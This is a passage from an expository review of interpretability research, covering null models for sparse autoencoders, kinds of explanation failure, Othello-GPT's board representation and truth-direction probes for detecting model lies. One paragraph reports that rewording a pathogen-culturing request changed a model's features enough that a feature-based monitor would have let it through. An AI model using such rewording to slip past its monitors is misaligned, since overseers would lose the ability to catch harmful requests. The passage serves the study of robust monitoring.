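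For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Sixteen sample features from the trained model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for samples from the control's early layers. The automatic scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a clear difference in single-layer models.

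The features differed more than their scores did. One feature from a random network responded to the word "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Features that respond to a single word are easy to describe, so they get high scores. In the trained model, a feature from the sixteenth layer had street addresses from several European countries among its top examples, and the language model described it as responding to numbers used as identifiers. It scored 0.957 even though it responded to many different numbers.

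To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. In the control it was high in every layer, because the features responded to many unrelated words. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found what the network learned, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

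### Why a random network can contain real structure

One reply to such results is that random networks preserve structure in their input, and that an autoencoder is right to find it. Suppose each word has a few of many possible properties. Let z be a list that is zero for every property the word lacks, and let the columns of a matrix D give each property a direction. The word's activation is then x = Dz, plus some noise. A random layer that multiplies this by a matrix W gives

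Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Each property now has a new direction, given by a column of WD, but the list z is unchanged, so it is still mostly zeros. An autoencoder trained on the random layer can recover these directions just as it could have recovered the original ones. On this view, a match with the null model shows that the structure exists but comes from the text.

Some of this structure may also come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one with only a few properties active at a time and one of pure noise. Autoencoders could describe the structured data with far fewer active units than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through the network, which suggests that random networks make almost any input look sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open how much the data and the architecture each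 contribute. Either way, the structure is present in the activations, but a researcher can't attribute it to training.

### Choosing a null model

Random weights are only one option, and different null models separate different sources of a result.

| Null model | What it keeps | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | architecture and input | whether the result depends on training |
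| Random layers, trained embeddings | what the network learned about single words | whether the layers add anything to the embeddings |
| One block of layers made random again | everything else the network learned | whether the result depends on that block |
| Randomly rotated activations | distances and angles between activations | whether single units matter, or only the overall geometry |
| Partly trained network | architecture and some learning | when in training the structure appears |
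| Shuffled labels | the activations | how well the method does when there is nothing to predict |

Control tasks for probes are similar to shuffled labels. Sutter and colleagues used random networks to test alignment maps. A linear probe gives much the same result after the activations are rotated, because its weights can be rotated to match. A claim about a single neuron should fail after the rotation if that neuron was special.

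The choice of null model can change a study's conclusion. In two of their random versions, Heap and colleagues gave each weight matrix the same mean and variance as in the trained model. These versions resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia's starting weights did, probably because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who used only the starting weights might have credited training with a difference that was due to the scale of the weights.

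Researchers can also randomise the interpretability method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma and Llama models while keeping parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction was random and fixed. In another, the conditions that activate each feature were random. In a third, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

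These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for the benchmarks. But the version with movable directions is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, so a learned component can make up to 0.6 of a direction's length. The result suggests that small adjustments to random directions are enough for a high score, which is a weaker claim than saying that random directions are as good as learned ones.

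Null models differ in how much computing they need. Rotating activations or shuffling labels requires no retraining of the network, but some tests require training a new sparse autoencoder for every random copy, which took Heap and colleagues about 70 hours of computing per version of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses for later tests.

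### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The same paper distinguishes four failures that researchers often lump together as fragility. They need different remedies.

Estimation error means that a result depends on the particular sample, random seed or analysis. The random BERT's correlations are one example, and sparse autoencoder benchmarks provide others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin evaluated the same autoencoder repeatedly with different seeds to see how much the scores varied. Two metrics in a standard suite failed several of his checks, and he recommends that researchers stop using them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure also affect automatic interpretability scores, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Repeated runs, larger samples and corrections for multiple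 tests reduce this error.

Misspecification occurs when none of the explanations a researcher allows fits the network well. For example, if a network stores the grammatical number of two nouns along separate directions, no linear probe can correctly classify all four combinations of singular and plural as agreeing or not agreeing. Collecting more sentences doesn't fix this, so the researcher has to allow another kind of explanation, such as a non-linear probe.

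Non-identifiability is the opposite problem, because too many explanations fit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a translation model tested on sentences in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el" might respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is biased, but if it responds to men, the model may just be following the grammar. Testing the model on "The doctor is the woman" would distinguish the two explanations, while more sentences of the original kind would not.

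The last failure is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what she claims, such as when she treats a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computed a property. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a test with artificial data. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. Three designs reproduced about 67% of the variance, a score researchers would normally consider fairly good, but one of those three had recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

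The fourth design recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. But when some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, it recovered only 43%, and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four still reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. Researchers had treated reconstruction, a measure of how well an autoencoder can rebuild activations, as evidence that the autoencoder had found the network's own directions.

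### When several explanations fit equally well

Null models and statistical corrections do little about non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the deepest of the four problems. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, including questions about interventions. The error of an explanation e is

error(e) = average of D(network's answer, answer according to e)

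D measures how far apart two answers are, and the average covers all the questions the researcher cares about. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation she allows has an equally low error.

A tiny network shows how this can fail. Its input x is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test whether a set of units explains the output, a researcher switches off all the others by setting them to 0:

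| Proposed explanation | Normal runs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | right | right | wrong if x = 0 |
| B alone | right | wrong if x = 0 | right |
| A and B | right | right | right |
| Neither | wrong if x = 1 | wrong | wrong |

In normal runs, the first three explanations predict the output perfectly. Choosing the simplest one would rule out "A and B", which is the correct explanation, and would leave a tie between the other two because A and B are interchangeable. Interventions on single units show which explanation is correct. When the researcher forces A to 1, the output is always 1, but if only B mattered, the output would follow x.

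Here the researcher knew which units to change. Large networks may have backup pathways that operate only in some contexts, like the attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when others fail. Nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal these pathways. The paper recommends that until researchers find such interventions, they report every explanation that fits, for example by saying "either pathway is sufficient".

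Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks to see how common the problem is. They found many incompatible explanations, both when they first located a circuit and then interpreted it, and when they started from an algorithm and looked for matching parts of the network. Many circuits remained even after they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour with as few parts as possible. Random networks also had multiple explanations.

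These were toy networks, and it is uncertain how the number of explanations changes with network size. Larger networks have more places to intervene, which could rule out more explanations, but they also have more parts from which explanations can be built. Some explanations that look incompatible may also be different descriptions of one algorithm, as the clock and pizza procedures arguably are. Still, Méloux and colleagues' result undermines the common argument that an explanation must be correct because it passed a demanding test. The result also matters to researchers who believe that every network carries out one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

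The remedy depends on the method. Many probes can fit the same data because the data are consistent with more than one answer, so it helps to allow fewer kinds of probe. But a network can have many sufficient circuits because it really is redundant, and then researchers need to run more tests on it, usually with more precise interventions.

### What authors should state

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to state three things so that readers can check a claim against its evidence:

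- **The estimand:** the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could measure it perfectly.
- **The intervention class:** the changes to the network that one would need to make in order to estimate it.
- **The equivalence class:** the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

They use a model that refuses harmful requests to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the prompts they tested. They can't yet say that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to trick the model.

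A third kind of claim concerns a single case. Suppose a user has tricked the model into answering a harmful request, and a researcher asks which change to the activations would have made it refuse. She can test a change directly by running the same prompt again with it. But extending the result to other prompts takes further assumptions about how the network works.

For the estimand, an author might specify the average change in the refusal rate over a named set of prompts. The equivalence class is harder to state because it includes hypotheses nobody has thought of. Joshi and colleagues explain it with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Someone who can only look at and weigh them can't tell them apart, but someone with a magnet can. Similarly, if the mood of the texts in a dataset always changes with their topic, no analysis of that dataset can separate the two in a network's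 activations.

Few authors will be able to describe the equivalence class completely, as the proposal requires, but even a partial description is useful. If the researchers who studied the tiny network had written "we did not intervene on A and B separately", readers would have known what remained open.

### Stability under paraphrase

Researchers can also look for artefacts by changing the input in ways that should not matter. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features for a sentence before and after a paraphrase. They tested sparse autoencoders and also transcoders, which are similar but reproduce what a feed-forward layer computes. Their measure is the Jaccard index:

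overlap = features on both lists / features on at least one list

If 12 of the 20 features stay the same, the two lists contain 28 different features between them, and the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary, a medium one replaced all the main words before the target word, and for a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. The table gives average overlaps across layers for some of the models:

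| Model and tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remained after a single word was changed, and 0.13 means that fewer than 5 remained after the rewriting. In GPT-2's least stable layer, the overlap after a major paraphrase was 0.05, or about 2 features. Ladner and Althoff treat all these figures as upper bounds, because another paraphrase might change more features.

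This matters if someone uses features to monitor a model. In one example, the features for a request concerned culturing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. A monitor that relied on them would have let the reworded request through.

However, the paraphrases may also have changed the model's computation. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the minor paraphrases, and in those cases a new list of features may correctly reflect a new computation. Dictionary synonyms also sometimes change a sentence's meaning. The figures therefore combine instability in the tool and in the model. Different tools gave very different figures on the same model, which suggests that the tool accounts for part of the instability.

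Stability alone would also be a poor goal. Ladner and Althoff point out that an autoencoder that activated the same features for every input would score a perfect 1 and reveal nothing about the model. They therefore also calculated guaranteed limits on how far an autoencoder's output can differ from the activation it is supposed to reproduce. After they retrained GPT-2's autoencoder with this in mind, the limit fell by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. They attribute this low number mainly to GPT-2 itself. A more direct test would use only paraphrases that leave the model's own activations almost unchanged, and check whether the features still differ.

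## A representation read in several ways: the board state in Othello-GPT

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each token names a square, such as C5, and the network learns to predict the next move. They did not give it the rules or tell it that the squares form a grid or that there are two colours. The network, called Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It is a popular test case because researchers can calculate the true board after every move and compare it with what they find inside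 the network.

The board state is not obvious from the list of moves. Suppose letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and black opens at C5. The white disc at D5 lies between C5 and black's disc at E5, so it turns black. If white answers at C6, the disc at D5 lies between C6 and white's disc at E4, so it turns white again. It has changed colour twice, but D5 does not appear in the list of moves, "C5, C6".

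Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because when the team removed every random game that began with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. The results below are for networks trained on random games unless stated otherwise.

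### Reading the board with the wrong labels

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on trained networks than on the untrained one, while the non-linear probes did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual objection that a non-linear probe might have computed the board itself. The untrained network provides some evidence against this, because the same kind of probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong there. But the probe did turn out to be doing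 a small part of the computation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels but never got above 75% with the old ones.

In the example above, white is about to move after C5, so the disc at C5 is "yours". After white's reply it is "mine", although it is still black. Let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

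c = r × t

If an activation encodes r and t along separate directions, a linear probe can't compute their product, just as it couldn't detect whether two nouns agreed in number. A non-linear probe can compute it, which is how it recovered the colours. The linear probes' 75% accuracy is also consistent with this. About 46% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified these and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 46 + 27 = 73%.

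The first reading was right that the activations carry information about the board, but it wrongly labelled the pieces as black or white, which made a linear format look non-linear. Labels relative to the player about to move fit the network's components better. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to moves by that player, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Relative labels also allow the same rules to be used for both players. One could still say that the network represents black and white in a format that also requires knowing whose turn it is, but this fits the attention heads less well.

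A linear probe for these labels works even in a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). That might suggest that the board is easier to infer than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of it one can predict without flipping any discs. Garg's predictor knew which squares players had used, who had played there and how long ago, and its accuracy served as a floor:

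share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 100% because the moves fully determine the board. For "mine" and "yours", the linear predictor scored 80.3% and the linear probe scored 98.6%, which closes 93% of the gap to the ceiling (18.3 of 19.7 points), so the activations clearly meet the information criterion. For "black" and "white", the linear probe scored 74.5%, below the floor of 76.2%, so the first study's linear probes for these labels were no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

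### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They worked out which moves would be legal on the changed board and compared them with the same number of the network's top predictions. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, where the network can't have memorised the right moves, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

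A change in one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, probably because it still received unaltered information about earlier moves. The team therefore repeated the change in five successive layers.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, which left 0.10 errors. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding a direction can cause effects that the direction never has in normal runs, as with the plural feature in Pythia. That explanation is less plausible here, because it is hard to see how a pathway the model doesn't normally use could produce the right set of legal moves for a thousand different boards.

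The interventions also show that the internal board can be wrong. After an intervention, the network predicts moves that are legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, so Harding's third criterion is met at least in principle. Her own test would instead be to correct a square that the network has represented incorrectly and check whether an illegal prediction disappears.

The network uses its internal board, but probably has other ways to predict a legal move. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore goes slightly too far in taking the interventions as proof that the board representation causally determines the network's output. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal, so the network may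 rely on simpler cues. Yet changing the internal board late in the game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### How the network works out the board

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes Othello and its variants by a starting board, an update rule that changes the board after each move, and a validation rule that gives the legal moves. Othello-GPT can't apply the update rule once per move, as an ordinary program would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, and the early layers that process the next move have no access to it.

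In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues looked for the procedure that the network uses to work out the board state. One neuron in the second layer follows a rule about a single column. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who has just moved. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also doesn't take into account who owns the discs at B4 and C4, so the neuron sometimes makes a wrong change, which later layers correct.

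The team found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the far end. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. The team thought the network probably relies on many independent local rules, but could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

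Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its value from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. The tree explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees, but it did much worse when they removed those neurons.

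The researchers then removed only the neurons that respond to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 8% of positions. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the explanation is incomplete because the move remained fairly probable without them in most positions.

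Other evidence points to more general machinery. Nanda and colleagues found directions that mark which discs the latest move has flipped. Subtracting such a direction made the network predict moves largely as if the disc had not flipped, and reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, proposes rules for how many discs to flip in a given direction before reaching one of the other player's. Singh and colleagues say their method does not cover such circuits. The mechanism criterion is only partly met, because researchers can describe many of the parts but don't have an algorithm that accounts for the whole network.

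A "bag of heuristics" is compatible with a representation of the board, because the neuron that responds to A4 changes the same internal board that the probes read. The local rules count only against the idea that the network learned Othello's update rule in a compact form. One participant in the online discussion of the 2024 analysis argued that a collection of such rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

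### New positions and new tasks

A network that almost always predicts a legal move may still represent little about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

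They therefore tested longer continuations. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations after both, and if the boards differ, it should accept some continuations after only one of the lists. In the table, precision is the share of distinctions the network makes between boards that turn out to be correct, and recall is the share of the correct distinctions that it makes. The last column shows how often games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of the network's moves with random legal ones.

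| Network | Same board treated alike | Precision | Recall | Legal games after replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The two networks have the same design, and both came from Li and colleagues. Non-linear probes had read the board from the championship network with 90.6% accuracy, which means about six wrong squares out of 64. The network's score of 0.00 may also be too harsh, because the order of moves in an expert game carries information about the players that could help a network predict expert moves. The results with replaced moves are harder to explain this way, since the replacements were all legal and the rules stayed the same. Even with 1% of moves replaced, only 66% of the championship network's games remained legal.

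Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether prior training on Othello makes a network learn new tasks in terms of the board. They trained their own 12-layer transformer on random games and retrained copies of it on 100 small sets of examples. In each set, every board had a random label of 0 or 1, regardless of the moves that led to it. They checked whether the copies gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and whether they distinguished between different boards. On both measures, a perfect score is 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

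The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for keeping different boards apart. A transformer with no prior training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not improved either score. The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 for keeping these apart, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. The researchers infer that it tends to group boards by their legal moves.

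The same paper also contains evidence for the other side. On three tasks that depend on the board, prior training helped considerably:

| Task | Without prior training | With prior training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The difference may come from the random labels. Two boards that differ in one square should get unrelated labels, but a network that encodes each square separately would tend to give them similar ones. It could do badly at distinguishing boards even if it represented every board perfectly. The general version of the test lets researchers restrict it to functions that change gradually with the state, but the Othello version allowed any assignment of labels. The score of 0.70 for treating the same board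 alike is more troubling, because it means the retrained copies also relied on something other than the board.

### The dispute over "world model"

Li and colleagues use "world model" for an understandable model of the process that produced the training sequences. By that definition, they have a strong case that the network has one. The network never saw a board, yet it developed an internal state for each square, and changing one of these states changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. This works even for impossible boards, where a long list of correlations between moves would not be expected to give the right answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to hearing someone call out legal moves during a game, then discovering two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. A listener would naturally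 conclude that the caller was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and report that the models learned highly similar features of the board. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model. The similarity strengthens the claim that the models contain information about the board, but it doesn't show that each model can use its representation of the board for anything besides predicting moves.

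Critics think the term "world model" implies more than this. They argue that a model of the world should help with unfamiliar situations and new problems, and that readers will expect it to. The championship network failed after a few unexpected legal moves, even though probes could read much of its board. The network in the 2025 study predicted legal moves almost perfectly, but copies of it trained on new labels did not consistently treat the same board alike. If the internal board is only good enough to determine the legal moves, it may be better to call it a representation for move prediction.

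Even on the original task, the network is less reliable than its highest-ranked moves suggest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% near the end. A program with the correct board and rules would give those moves zero probability. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke, but Cao and colleagues left open whether the network uses that information.

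The critics' evidence is decisive against the championship network but much weaker against networks trained on random games, which passed the 2024 tests and transferred well to the three board tasks. The claim that these networks represent the board in order to predict legal moves is well supported, but the claim that they have a general-purpose model of Othello is not. A more direct test would combine the two lines of research by retraining the network to output which colour has more discs, changing one disc on its internal board, and checking whether the output changes to match the new count.

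## Truth directions and the claim that a model believes something

Several teams have found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. They call these truth directions, and some say the directions encode the model's beliefs. This is a stronger claim than saying that Othello-GPT represents the board state or that BERT represents grammatical number, because a belief is a representation that a system takes to be true and relies on. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, they might catch it asserting something it believes to be false.

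### Reading truth from activations

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that a model trained to predict text can make better predictions if it registers whether a statement is true. For example, a text is likely to call "The sun orbits the Earth" an old misconception in the next sentence, but after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to turn to the other planets.

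Researchers tested whether a non-linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones. They collected 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Most came from tables of facts. For instance, a true statement paired hydrogen with its own atomic number, and a false one paired it with another element's. The researchers trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic.

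| Source of the prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 2 7B, best layer | 83% |
| Probe on OPT-6.7b, best layer | 71% |
| Probe on BERT | 54% |
| OPT-6.7b's own answers, after a few examples | 54% |

BERT serves as a rough control. The same kind of probe did little better than guessing on BERT's activations, so wording alone probably doesn't distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The probe was also too small to memorise much, since it reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data when the labels were shuffled, compared with 86.4% for the real labels.

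The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, scoring 56–64% depending on the layer. Its accuracy rose to 65–71% when Azaria and Mitchell raised the score required to count a sentence as true. Some of these sentences were hard to label. All three human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

Azaria and Mitchell describe their probe as extracting what the model "believes". Their experiment is good evidence for Harding's first criterion, information. But they did not intervene on the activations, so the experiment does not show whether the models use this information.

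### Probes that stumble over "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger Llama model and got similar results. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three late layers.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
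|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, or about 18% of the time for scientific facts. The probes were actually right 37–41% of the time, which suggests that they often, but not always, treated a statement and its negation alike. The additional training helped only a little, even though it included the original version of every test statement and negated statements about the other topic.

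Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned another property that coincides with truth in the training data. They list many candidates, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". As with the unit that tracks the nearest noun, researchers need sentences that fit some of the rival labels but not others.

It is unusually hard to find sentences that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Researchers can use only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also easy to verify, widely believed and printed in textbooks. Even with careful labelling, a probe for the wrong property can score better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If such a statement is labelled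 true, the labels match common belief better than they match truth.

### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. As Levinstein and Herrmann describe it, researchers collect pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, record the model's activation for each, and train a probe p to minimise the average of

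loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Without the confidence loss, the probe could minimize the consistency loss by assigning 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
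|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the loss always rewards extreme answers. If a model were only 60% confident in a statement, the search would still push the probe towards 99%, so the probe's output does not measure how confident the model is.

Burns and colleagues often got over 80% accuracy with this method, and slightly better results than from the models' own answers. The weakest result, 62.1%, was for GPT-J, the only model in their study that generates text the way GPT-2 and Llama do.

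The loss formula doesn't include whether a statement is true, so a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has a loss of zero but is right half the time. Burns and colleagues anticipated this and tried to prevent it by giving the activations of the two groups the same mean and spread. But when Levinstein and Herrmann ran the search on Llama, the probe for the last layer detected negation, giving affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Across their experiments, probes reached a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, where 50% is the lowest possible score because researchers may swap the two answers.

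Better normalisation might hide the word "not", but the underlying problem would remain. The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 for any proposition A, including "the statement is true and most people believe it". A probe for that property can therefore satisfy the formula just as well as a probe for truth.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that the unsupervised search can find properties other than truth. A talk about this work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes a task in which the model had to classify what a text was about, such as a company or an animal. The prompt also mentioned Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half the probes learned a property tied to Alice's opinion instead of the truth. Her answers are as consistent as the true ones, so the loss does not distinguish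 them, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

### New datasets and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded to these failures with simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", negated versions of them, and pairs of statements joined by "and". They used activation patching to choose which activations to study and found truth directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures. Williams and colleagues add that Marks and Tegmark's interventions gave evidence that these parts of the network affect its output in the appropriate way. This answers part of Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, because it concerns whether the network uses the information as well as whether it contains it.

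In the same year, Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the trouble with negation. They described activations in terms of two directions, one for truth in general and another along which true and false swap sides when a sentence is negated. Suppose these directions are at right angles and nothing else varies. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will combine the two directions, and its score will be

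score = τ × (G + s × P)

where G and P are the variances along the general direction and the other one. If P is larger than G, the probe gets affirmative statements right and negated ones exactly the wrong way round.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured P and G in Llama 3.1 8B as shares of the variation related to truth. At layer 7, P was about 0.38 and G about 0.10, which gives a score of 0.48τ for affirmative statements and −0.28τ for negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both shares were about 0.33, so the formula gives negated statements a score of zero. In the middle layers, G became the larger share.

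Their probes behaved much as this calculation suggests. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one. By the middle layers it handled both kinds well. A study of layer 7 alone would have reported a truth direction that works almost perfectly on affirmative statements but fails on negated ones.

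The choice of layer doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. They also used an older model, non-linear probes and more varied statements, and any of these differences may have affected the results.

The evidence that a model uses a truth direction also has limits. The Gemma experiment described at the start showed that a truth probe can mix information the model relies on with information it mostly does not use.

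### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the representation is generally right about things the model is in a position to know | a probe's accuracy on well-known facts |
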